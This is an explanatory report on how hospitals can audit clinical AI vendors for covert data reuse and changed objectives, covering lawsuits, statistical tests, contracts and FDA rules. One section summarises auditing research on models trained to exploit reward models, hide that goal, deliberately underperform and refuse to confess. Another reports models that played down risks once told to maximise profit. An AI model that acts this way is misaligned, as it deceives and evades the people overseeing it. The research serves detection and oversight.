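Hospitals will rarely be able to run the canary test on their own. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes an auditor who has only a single deployed model to test but can still obtain a loss or confidence score for each example. A hospital sees only the scribe's finished notes, so it would need the vendor to supply the scores or let an outside auditor measure them. The vendor might also have used the recordings in a model that the hospital doesn't know exists.

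A model may also remember too little of a record it saw once for a test to detect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added invented conversations to a model's training data once, some with a rare word fragment attached, and found that some membership tests worked clearly better than others. A negative result therefore depends partly on the choice of marker and test.

Good privacy protection weakens the test further. Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect a model. As Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, explains, it also limits every membership test:

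TPR / FPR ≤ exp(ε).

Here TPR is the share of training records the test correctly identifies, FPR is the share of other records it wrongly flags, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and an FPR of 5%, a test could catch a planted record, or canary, at most 13.6% of the time. Strong privacy protection could therefore make a vendor's unauthorized use of patient records almost impossible to prove with a single canary.

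### Comparing successive terms

A contract may already give the vendor the right to use the data in new ways, or the vendor may try to add that right later. The hospital should keep dated copies of the contract, data agreement, privacy policy and list of subcontractors, and compare each new version line by line. Changing "to provide the service" to "to provide and improve our services" could allow the vendor to use recordings of consultations for training.

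A contract's meaning can also widen while its wording stays the same. In June 2026, Abridge, whose scribe is at the center of several lawsuits, announced that it was expanding from notes into real-time claims, nursing workflows and custom models (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*). Abridge did this openly, but if a contract defines "the services" as whatever a vendor currently offers, a similar expansion would allow new uses of the data without an edit to the contract.

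The FTC has objected to quiet changes in data terms for two decades. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, with changing its privacy policy, without telling customers, to allow data sharing. 1Health made a similar change after purchase in 2020, when it widened the types of companies that could receive data it had already collected. When the FTC announced its charges against 1Health in 2023, Samuel Levine, who then led its consumer protection bureau, said companies could not unilaterally apply material changes in a privacy policy to data they already held. 1Health had to pay $75,000 and obtain customers' express consent before sharing their health data.

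In a February 2024 post, the FTC applied the principle to AI, warning that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The commission later removed at least three other AI posts written under the same leadership, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. The February 2024 post was still online in May 2026.

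The post is a warning and not a rule. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement*, which withdrew a separate statement about health apps in September 2026, notes that guidance generally creates no binding obligations, but it also calls health privacy a top priority. The FTC's present leadership has also proposed a policy on AI companies that distort outputs to serve undisclosed objectives. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a company can avoid deceiving people under the proposal by disclosing the objective, but not in fine print or buried in its terms of service. The FTC's announcement concentrates on ideological objectives, so the proposal only indirectly supports a hospital's complaint about data.

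Gateway and 1Health made their promises directly to consumers, and none of these cases involved a vendor's contract with a hospital. A scribe vendor makes many of its promises in such a contract, which patients never see.

### Reuse that leaves no trace on the hospital's network

When a vendor hosts the system, the recordings are already on servers it owns or rents. Copying them to a training system or sending them to a buyer creates no traffic at the hospital. The inventory stays the same, and the terms may too. Unless a marked record turns up, the hospital has to rely on contract terms, an inspection of the vendor's systems or an insider's disclosure.

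In a documented case from outside medicine, the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai nearly three million users' photos in September 2014, along with demographic and location data, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, which paid nothing for the data and signed no agreement limiting its use. OkCupid's privacy policy did not permit the transfer, so comparing successive versions of the policy would not have revealed it. The FTC alleges that OkCupid and its parent company concealed the transfer for years, and that OkCupid denied involvement when the *New York Times* was preparing a story about it.

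OkCupid used data it already held for a new purpose, but it broke its terms rather than changing them. The case ended in a proposed settlement in March 2026. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) describes it as the first privacy action of its kind under the FTC's current chair. The order does not require notice to users.

Outsiders can sometimes detect only part of the data sharing. In July 2026 the FTC sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers for allegedly sharing customers' health information with advertising platforms. MLex's *Hims & Hers accused of deceptive privacy practices by US FTC* (2026) reports that the company allegedly used both tracking technologies and customer lists that it passed to platforms such as Meta and Snap. An outsider can often detect a tracker because it makes the customer's own browser or phone contact another company. The same check would miss a list sent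 from the company's servers. As with OkCupid, the company is accused of breaking its privacy promises, not of quietly changing its terms.

### Lawsuits over AI scribe recordings

Since late 2025, patients have sued several US health systems over Abridge's scribe. They mainly allege that clinicians recorded them without proper consent, which is different from a vendor changing a product after a hospital bought it.

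| Health system | Filed | Main allegation | Was it a later change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp HealthCare, California | November 2025 | Recording without consent | No, Sharp allegedly recorded from the start |
| Sutter Health and MemorialCare, California | April 2026 | Recording without consent | No, the suit challenges the original rollout |
| Allegheny Health Network, Pennsylvania | By November 2026 | Use of the scribe broke wiretapping law | No, the suit challenges the scribe itself |
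| Dayton Children's Hospital, Ohio | November 2026 | Recording without consent, and use of recordings to improve Abridge's products | Recording was there from the start; when the alleged reuse began is unclear |

*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Sharp began using Abridge in April 2025. The complaint also accuses Sharp of falsely documenting that patients had agreed to be recorded. The patient who sued learned from his notes that a clinic had recorded his July appointment, according to *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* in Becker's Hospital Review. If the allegation is true, an audit of consent records alone would have missed the problem, because the false entries would have looked like valid consent. Sharp said it could not comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax.

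The suit against Sutter and MemorialCare followed rollouts that the two organizations announced in March and April 2024, according to Paubox's *Sutter and MemorialCare face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits*. The Pennsylvania suit, which O'Brien (2026) reports in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, also objects to the scribe being used at all.

The Dayton suit comes closest to alleging a new use of data. It claims that recordings went to Abridge's servers and that the company used them to improve its products, according to *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026). WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which a parent whose children had received mental health care at the hospital says nobody mentioned that the tool was "listening,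 capturing, and preserving every word spoken in the room". The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Even if they are true, the hospital may have agreed to this use in its contract, in which case it would have known about the use even though patients did not.

Courts have begun to decide what such plaintiffs must show. In August 2025 a federal judge in California let a customer sue ConverseNow, whose AI takes restaurants' telephone orders. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) explains that the judge adopted a "capability" test under the state's wiretapping law, by which a vendor can count as a third party to a conversation if it can use the recording for its own purposes, whether or not it has. That reasoning could help patients elsewhere, who can rarely prove what happened on a vendor's servers. A year later,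 another federal judge in California allowed claims of interception and voice-data collection against the transcription company Otter.ai to proceed, according to Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Both rulings came at an early stage, and neither involved a hospital.

Patients may be unable to check how much an AI scribe recorded, because they may not be able to get the audio. AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington State judge ruled that exam-room audio is for administrative purposes, much like a doctor's handwritten notes, and that patients have no right to it.

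### The vendors' case for wider use

Vendors have good reasons to want more data and to keep it longer. If a scribe writes the wrong drug name, engineers may need the recording to find out whether the speech recognition misheard it or the language model invented it. Doctors' corrections show which mistakes recur. Recordings from many hospitals can also make a scribe more accurate with children, unfamiliar accents and uncommon diseases, which a small test collection may barely cover. A vendor that could never learn from its customers' data would have trouble correcting errors that harm their patients.

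Investigating an error may mean keeping a few recordings for a few weeks, and training a better scribe may take many more, but neither requires selling data or building an unrelated product. Removing names doesn't fully solve the privacy problem, because a voice can identify a person, and an unusual medical history sometimes can too.

In return for allowing wider use of patient data, hospitals commonly ask for a list of permitted purposes, a ban on selling the data, a fixed deletion date and a way for patients to opt out. They may also ask for advance notice of changes and a right to inspect the vendor's systems. An early deletion date conflicts with the hospital's need for old recordings in a billing audit, but the hospital can keep its audit sample on its own servers while the vendor deletes its copies.

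## Establishing which objective a changed model now serves

Suppose a hospital has confirmed that its vendor changed a triage tool in March, and that the new version rates 4% of patients one urgency level lower than the old version. The hospital still does not know why. The vendor might have corrected a fault, made a mistake, moved to a cheaper model or tuned the tool to clear the waiting room faster. Any of these could produce a shift of the same size, so the hospital has to look for other evidence that would distinguish between them.

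| Explanation | Cases that should move | Effect of a commercial fact, such as the patient's insurer | Records the vendor should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fix | Those the fault affected | No new effect | A fault report from before the release and tests of the repair |
| Regression | Often a scattered set, in both directions | Usually no new effect | No reason for the shift, and perhaps a later bug report |
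| Cost saving | Often harder or rarer cases, in both directions | None intended, but a new model may bring one | A plan to cut computing costs, or a new supplier |
| New objective | Mostly borderline cases, in the profitable direction | Sometimes a new effect | A target, a forecast of savings or a changed reward |

If the vendor explains the change, the hospital can test the explanation against the cases whose ratings changed. For example, if the vendor says that the old version overrated young patients with a fast pulse, those patients should account for most of the shift. If half of the patients whose ratings changed are over 70 with a normal pulse, the explanation is at best incomplete. The hospital can also check what later happened to the patients, but harm could result from a regression in performance as well as from a new objective.

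### The paired-case test

A paired-case test is more direct. The hospital submits two clinically identical cases that differ in one fact that should matter only to someone with a commercial interest, such as the insurer or how full the wards are. If the outputs differ, the system is responding to that fact.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses this design to look for social bias. The researchers first run each case without any social context, then add exactly one phrase:

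xᵢⱼ = xᵢ ⊕ cⱼ.

Here xᵢ is the original case, cⱼ is the added phrase, and ⊕ appends the phrase to the case. One phrase states that the patient is uninsured. The symptoms, vital signs, examination findings and expected need for resources stay the same.

To look for a new objective, the hospital has to run the pairs through both the old and new versions, because the old one may already have responded to the commercial fact. If the vendor won't keep the old version available, the hospital needs stored outputs from before the change. The pairs therefore belong in the audit set from the day the hospital accepts the system.

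To test whether a tool now serves throughput, a hospital writes 400 pairs of borderline emergency cases. The wards are 70% full in one case of each pair and 98% full in the other. The hospital then counts how often the tool gives the two cases different urgency levels.

| Result for the pair | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Lower urgency when the wards are full | 5 | 40 |
| Lower urgency when the wards have space | 3 | 6 |
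| Same urgency | 392 | 354 |

Under the new version, 46 pairs differ, 40 of them in the same direction. By the sign test used for replayed cases, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 3 million tries. The old version showed almost no such pattern. A full ward does not make a patient less sick, so a safety fix is a poor explanation for the pattern in the new version.

The commercial fact must be one that should not affect the output being tested. Ward occupancy should not affect a judgement of how sick someone is, but a tool that recommends where to send patients may properly consider it. The hospital must also be able to control the value the tool receives. If the tool reads occupancy from a live feed, staff need a test copy in which they can enter a false figure.

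**An example for billing.** A hospital records actors performing 60 scripted consultations. It enters each recording into its AI scribe under two invented patients, one whose insurer pays more for extra diagnoses and one whose insurer does not. Because the scribe's notes vary, the hospital generates five for each patient and averages the number of diagnoses. The last two rows of the table show alternative ways the vendor might have retuned the scribe.

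| Version of the scribe | Insurer pays more for extra diagnoses | Insurer pays the same | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| New, tuned by insurer | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| New, tuned for everyone | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.1 |

If the vendor tuned the scribe by insurer, the gap grows by 0.6 diagnoses per note. Suppose the growth varies between scripts with a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error for 60 scripts is 1/√60, or about 0.13, so growth of 0.6 is more than four standard errors from zero and very unlikely to be chance. The patients whose insurer pays the same also gained 0.2 diagnoses, which could reflect a general effort to write fuller notes.

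In the last row, the vendor escapes the test by setting the scribe to list more conditions for every patient. Both members of each pair gain the same number, so the gap stays at 0.1. The hospital's income would still rise as much as with the version tuned by insurer, because patients whose insurers pay for extra diagnoses gain 0.8 in both versions. A triage vendor could likewise move a cutoff for all patients, whether or not the wards are full.

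For billing, the hospital can partly close this gap by varying the diagnosis. Each pair of scripts differs only in which mild condition it mentions, one that raises payment or an equally mild one that does not. If the old scribe listed each condition in 30% of notes, and the new one lists the first in 80% and the second still in 30%, the change tracks payment. These pairs are less exact, since no two conditions are clinically identical, and doctors would have to agree beforehand that both matter equally to the visit. A uniform shift toward throughput has no equivalent test, because a cutoff lowered for everyone does not vary with any commercial fact.

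A rough calculation shows how much the result should change the hospital's mind. Suppose 5% of unexplained changes serve a new objective, and that a commercial gap appears after 60% of those changes and 5% of the others. If a gap appears, the probability of a new objective is

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 39%.

If no gap appears, the probability falls only from 5% to about 2%. These inputs are guesses, but with any similar figures a positive result would justify demanding the vendor's records but not accusing the vendor. A negative result would add little information, because most changes are innocent anyway and the test would miss a uniform shift.

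### Commercial gaps that nobody intended

Language models often treat clinically identical patients differently even when nobody has tuned them to do so. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 social variations. The models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients with high incomes. A hospital that saw this pattern after testing only one version of its own product might wrongly conclude that the vendor had tuned the model to sell more scans.

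The gaps also differ between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that their biases varied for the same task. One, Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often. A vendor that switched to a cheaper language model could therefore accidentally introduce a new response to insurance status. If the vendor names the new model, the hospital can run the pairs through it directly, without the vendor's prompt. If the gap also appears in that test, it probably came from the model.

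Even a well-controlled comparison may leave the cause unknown. *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction* had GPT-4o simulate an insurer's decisions about surgery for tongue cancer. The model denied the more complex reconstruction more often when patients were older, Black, Hispanic or poorer, and recommended a simple skin graft instead. The researchers could not identify the source of the bias because they did not know enough about how OpenAI had developed the model.

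Small changes in wording can also change a model's output. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares triage recommendations from language models with those of physicians when only the patient's gender or the tone of the message changes. A hospital can measure this noise with placebo pairs, which differ only by an irrelevant phrase, such as where the patient parked, that is as long as the commercial phrase being tested. If placebo phrases change the output in 8% of pairs and the commercial phrase does too, that is weak evidence of a commercial objective, unless the commercial phrase's effects all go in the same direction.

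### Searching for an objective that nobody has guessed

A hospital can use a paired-case test to check a suspicion it already has. AI safety researchers have studied a harder problem, in which auditors must work out what a model's makers secretly trained it to do.

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that the hidden material included 52 reward-model biases and that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of researchers' work.

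Auditors did worse in another 2025 exercise, where they had to identify which two of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Sheshadri and colleagues add that black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the search many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly promoting itself. They also trained the models not to confess when asked. The agent questioned each model, using different tools in different runs, and made ten guesses about the behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

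| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs access to the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | No | 58.0% |
| A second model helps get the target to write the user's side of conversations | No | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the first words of the target's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

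The best tools did not require access to the model's internals. Tools that used the internals helped with some models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one of the easier groups, but they did slightly worse than chat alone on models trained more strongly against confessing. In the hardest group, where models had learned their behavior from example conversations and had also received that stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

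These results may overstate how well a hospital would do. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow, deliberately implanted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Ten guesses are also too many for a hospital, which would lose credibility if it accused its vendor of ten different motives. The agent could also write the model's standing instructions and control how its answers began, while a hospital can only give its scribe a recording and read the note.

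Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one, and the agent sometimes saw good evidence without understanding it. Unlike the agent, a hospital can start from a short list of possible objectives, because a clinical AI vendor has only a few obvious ways to profit. The hospital also usually has outputs from before the change, which the agent lacked.

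### Comparing two versions from inside

If an auditor can get both versions of a model, they can limit the search to what differs between them. Researchers call this model diffing, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as looking for differences in two models' features or circuits. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to something people can name, and a circuit is a group of connected features.

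A feature that appears only in the new version might seem to be what the vendor added. But the tool that extracts features also has to learn from examples, and new examples can make it find new features in an unchanged model. The review describes a way to separate the two effects. Researchers first train the tool on the old model with the old data, and then adapt it in stages:

1. They show it the old model processing the new data.
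2. They show it the new model processing the old data.
3. They show it the new model processing the new data.

Only features exclusive to the last stage are likely to have come from the retraining. This reasoning may fail if the two models have different architectures, for example because a scribe vendor has switched suppliers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison to such pairs, but it covers language models in general. A difference between two suppliers' models also may not reflect any choice by the scribe's vendor.

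*Diff Mining* requires less access. Kocher and colleagues use only logits, the raw scores a language model gives to every possible next word or word fragment before turning them into probabilities. They feed both versions the same ordinary text and calculate

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_new(x) − ℓᵛ_old(x),

where ℓᵛ(x) is the logit for fragment v after text x. At each position they list the fragments whose scores rose most, then count which fragments appear on these lists most often. A model trained on false facts about baking cakes gave higher scores to "cake" and "culinary" even though the text had nothing to do with baking. If a vendor had trained a scribe to justify higher bills, the list might contain words such as "chronic" and "complicated".

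The method pointed to more than a third of the biases deliberately implanted in test models, without any targeted questions. It still worked when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. A vendor might add unrelated text for ordinary reasons. But the lists also include words that reflect incidental features of the training text. One cluster from the cake model consisted almost entirely of words in capitals, because the training documents had headings in capitals. An auditor would still have to show that a suspicious word reflected an objective and not, for instance, training on a batch of notes from a kidney clinic.

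A hospital may be able to get much of the benefit of examining a model's internals from its outputs alone. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, once with internal features and once by having a language model describe how their answers differed. Both methods found undocumented differences and were about equally accurate. The newer preview version used tables in 13.9% of answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version. A hospital could give a language model several hundred notes from the old and new versions of its own system and ask for differences, then count how often each proposed difference appears in a fresh set of notes. This might reveal a change no one at the hospital had thought to test for.

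None of these experiments tested a clinical product. They are most relevant to AI scribes, which contain language models. Many triage and alert models are simpler, so their internals are easier to compare. If the two versions are regression formulas, an auditor who has both can see which inputs gained weight. But with any kind of model, comparing the weights will miss a change in a threshold or prompt. It also can't distinguish a vendor that wanted more billing from one that wanted thorough notes if both trained on the same examples.

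### Records of what the vendor wanted

Records can show purpose more directly, as Practice Fusion's internal emails did. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict case won a court order for similar records. A hospital will usually get less, but ordinary technical records can still rule out some explanations.

- **Change logs** should give the date, the component, the old and new settings, who requested the change and why. A log entry written before the release is much better evidence than an explanation the vendor offers after a complaint.
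- **Version identifiers** let the hospital match outputs to releases. They are only labels, and a vendor can change a prompt without changing the number.
- **Validation reports** show what the vendor measured before deciding to release an update. If a report on a triage tool covers waiting times in detail and omits patients who deteriorated after a low rating, the vendor was probably aiming at throughput.
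- **Sales and bonus targets** show what the vendor rewards. An engineer whose bonus depends on customers' revenue has a motive to favor billing, but the target does not prove that a particular update served it.

The hospital should search its own records too, in case someone there asked for the change.

### What a fingerprint proves

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 256 bits, and changing a single number in the file produces a different string. If the vendor gives the hospital the fingerprint of the model's weights at acceptance, and an auditor gets the same fingerprint from the vendor's file a year later, the two files contain the same weights.

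A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the live system uses the verified file. The vendor could show the auditor an old copy while running another model for patients. To rule this out, the auditor has to compute the fingerprint on the servers that handle live requests, or rely on specialized hardware that signs a record of what it loaded. As a further check, the auditor can run the audit set through both the verified file and the live system and compare the outputs.

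A different fingerprint is weak evidence of a different objective. Saving identical weights in a new file format changes the fingerprint, and so does a legitimate security fix inside the same file. The fingerprint also doesn't measure how large a change was.

The main limitation of checking a model's weights is that prompts, thresholds, output rules and staff targets lie outside them. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested the effect of a prompt alone in 3,600 trials with eight language models. The models judged ambiguous signs of safety violations, and some of the otherwise identical prompts included an instruction to maximize profitability. With that instruction, the models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often and recommended telling the board 13.9 points less often, although nothing in the prompt told them to play down risks. The trials concerned business decisions,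 not patients, but a hospital that relied on a fingerprint of the weights would miss this kind of change.

A vendor can extend the fingerprint by putting the weights, prompt, templates, thresholds and output rules into one package and computing a fingerprint of the whole, without revealing the contents. However, the hospital could work out a short secret, such as a whole-number threshold between 0 and 100, by computing the fingerprint of each of the 101 possible values until one matched. To prevent this, the vendor can add a long random number to the package and later give an auditor both the number and the contents. The auditor can then confirm that these are the original settings and not a version the vendor wrote after the complaint.

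Such a package cannot include a target that managers set for staff, such as naviHealth's target for length of stay. A scribe vendor that rents its language model may be unable to supply a fingerprint of the weights, since only the model's maker has them, but it could still fingerprint its own prompts and rules.

### Contract terms that preserve the evidence

A hospital can rarely obtain any of this after a dispute has begun unless its contract already requires it. The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), from a US industry coalition called the Health Sector Coordinating Council, provides sample contract wording. Its contributors include staff of hospitals, insurers and device makers such as Philips and Boston Scientific. The guide mainly covers cybersecurity, so a hospital worried about covert objectives would need to add to the wording.

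| Term | What the council's sample wording provides | What a hospital could add |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Detailed release notes 30 days before an update | Every change to a prompt, threshold, rule or reward, with the reason |
| Pinned version | The right to delay or reject updates that fail validation | No change of any kind under an existing version number |
| Test endpoint | A test environment that receives each update first | The same settings as the live system, and permission to run audit sets |
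| Old versions | Help in returning to the previous version if an update causes instability or worse performance | Access to old versions for testing for a fixed period, whatever the reason |
| Audit rights | Inspection on 30 days' notice, including by outside auditors | Tuning targets, and any pay linked to customers' billing or patient flow |

The additions matter because a covert change of objective could comply with the sample wording. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that vendors obtain approval for updates that alter the model's architecture, default security settings, data processing or connections to other systems. A new threshold or an extra line in a prompt may not fall into any of these categories. An AI scribe changed to increase billing could pass validation if validation measures only the accuracy of its notes. Because the audit clause covers compliance with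 the agreement, an auditor might have nothing to check such a change against unless the agreement addresses it. The contract should therefore state the system's objective and require the vendor to disclose any change to it.

Two of the sample clauses could obstruct detection. One forbids the hospital to reverse engineer the product or try to extract the model, and a vendor might invoke it against a hospital that ran thousands of test cases through the model. Another treats performance benchmarks as confidential, which could stop hospitals from comparing results after an update. The contract should exempt such testing and comparison from these clauses.

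The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health care and technology organizations, issued less specific guidance in 2025. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and to settle during contract negotiations who will monitor it. It also recommends a channel for vendors to report model changes that might call for an extra performance check. It suggests audit rights only for enforcing agreements about data use, and these rights would not necessarily give a hospital access to thresholds or prompts.

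The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to check tools more often if they inform clinical decisions, and only periodically if they help with administration or documentation. This is sensible for patient safety, but it puts AI scribes among the products that hospitals check least, even though they are where a shift toward increasing billing would be most profitable.

In 2026, CHAI followed up with governance playbooks and the Joint Commission with a voluntary certification for hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certification covers how a hospital governs and monitors its AI, not individual products, so it offers no assurance about a vendor's objective. The playbooks are more useful for contracts. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) explains that they cover audit rights and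 exit clauses and include example AI addendums from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente.

### Vendors' objections

Vendors can reasonably object that prompts, thresholds and training methods are trade secrets. Beckman Coulter gave this reason for withholding TriageGO's cutoffs. A competitor that obtained a scribe's prompt could copy months of work, and hospital staff who knew an exact cutoff might adjust what they entered to get the result they wanted. As a compromise, outside auditors could inspect the settings and report only whether the vendor had changed the objective. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's wording lets a hospital send in auditors under a duty of confidentiality. Fingerprints of the whole package would let the vendor keep its settings private until such an inspection.

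The need for urgent fixes is a stronger objection to advance notice. If a scribe begins to confuse two drug names, waiting 30 days to correct it would harm patients. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions within days of releasing its sycophantic update, and a strict notice clause would have delayed that correction. The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests 72 hours' notice for security patches, but even that may be too long for a dangerous clinical error. A contract could allow an immediate fix if the vendor notifies the hospital the same day, records the reason and keeps the previous version for testing. The hospital would run its audit set after the fix. To stop vendors from labelling ordinary updates as urgent, the contract could require them to reverse any emergency change they cannot justify within a month.

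Keeping old versions is expensive, and an old version may contain the security flaw that an update repaired. The vendor can reduce that risk by running it only on an isolated test system without real patients' data. If the vendor rents its language model, it may have no control over that model. The National Law Review warns that such suppliers' terms may conflict with the customer's requirements, and advises stating in the contract who is responsible. If the supplier withdraws a model, the scribe's vendor can at least give the hospital notice and let it run its audit set one last time and store the outputs for comparison.

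Vendors may also resist sole responsibility for changes that customers can make themselves. *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that vendors may prefer to divide obligations according to who controls each process. A hospital could accept this for change logs. The vendor would log its prompts, rules and model updates, the hospital would log its thresholds and templates, and each would have to explain only its own entries.

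Large health systems can probably win many of these terms, but small clinics have limited negotiating power, as CHAI acknowledges. They can borrow wording from the published addendums, or from the Intellectual Property Owners Association's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026), which includes fallback positions. Shared auditors would help them more, because few clinics could afford to inspect a vendor alone. In 2023, CHAI proposed a national network of laboratories to assess health AI, but it later scrapped the plan, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

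## What US regulators can see and require

A clinic too small to win audit rights from its vendor may have to rely on a regulator to check the product. Whether a US regulator will do so depends mainly on the product's function. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device, including changes to it. Other agencies oversee billing, insurers' coverage decisions and the use of patient data. None of these agencies has the specific job of checking whether a vendor has changed a product's objective.

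### Which products the FDA regulates

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA has authority over software only if the software meets the legal definition of a device. In 2016 Congress excluded software for administrative support of a health care facility and software that serves as electronic patient records. It also excluded decision support software that does not analyze medical images or signals, works from medical information about the patient, gives its recommendations to a health professional, and allows the professional to review the basis for them independently.

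The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. It had been wary of software that gives one recommendation instead of several. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce its requirements for such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

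Urgency still makes regulation more likely. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* gives the FDA's example of software that can escape regulation, which estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results. Software that predicts an imminent event can't escape it. According to the National Law Review, the FDA is also likely to regulate software that issues time-critical directives or obscures its logic.

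| Product | Probably a device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Triage model | Yes | It predicts events that may be hours away, and staff act on it at once |
| AI scribe that only writes notes | No | It helps to keep patient records |
| AI scribe that also recommends treatment | Depends | It has to meet the four conditions for decision support |
| Billing tool | No | It provides administrative support |
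| Insurer's review algorithm | No | It helps to decide payment, not treatment |

The vendor makes the first judgement about its own product, which the Congressional Research Service notes can be difficult. The Service also reports that by June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, the technology in AI scribes. The FDA therefore largely lacks a view of scribes and coding tools, the two commercial products most likely to gain from higher billing.

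A covert change of objective could in principle bring an exempt product back under the FDA's authority. Suppose a vendor retunes a decision support tool to base its advice partly on how full the wards are, but the screen shows only the patient's symptoms and test results. Clinicians could no longer review the real basis for the advice, so the tool would fail one of the four conditions for exemption. But the FDA would learn of this only if the vendor or someone else reported it. The condition has also been hard to apply when vendors are hiding nothing. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) says the previous guidance, from 2022, seemed to require almost impossible disclosures, and developers did not know how much they could explain without revealing trade secrets.

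### How a change to a regulated device reaches hospitals

Suppose the maker of an FDA-cleared triage tool moves a cutoff, and 4% of patients now get a rating one level less urgent. Like most AI devices, the tool reached the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows its device is substantially equivalent to one already being sold.

The manufacturer decides whether the change needs another 510(k). FDA regulations require one if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. A cautious manufacturer would probably submit one here, because a less urgent rating can delay treatment. A less cautious one might argue that the change is not significant, because the tool still sorts patients by urgency and a nurse still confirms every rating.

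If the manufacturer decides against a submission, it records its reasons in an internal document, which the industry calls a letter to file, and can then release the new cutoff. It does not send the letter to the FDA, although an inspector can ask for it during a visit.

The manufacturer may also have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), like the one that covered the heart scan tool in Cleveland. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI devices dates from August 18, 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a plan should list specific, limited and verifiable changes, along with the methods and acceptance criteria for testing them. The manufacturer must follow the plan exactly and needs a new submission for any change that is not in the plan or fails its criteria.

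| Route | Who approves the change | What the FDA sees | What the hospital learns | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New submission | The FDA, before release | The change and the test results | Revised labeling | A summary of the FDA's decision |
| Letter to file | The manufacturer | Nothing, unless an inspector asks | Whatever the manufacturer or the contract provides | Usually nothing |
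| PCCP | The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer approves each change under it | The plan, but test results only if an inspector asks | Notice of updates, as the plan describes | A description of the plan |

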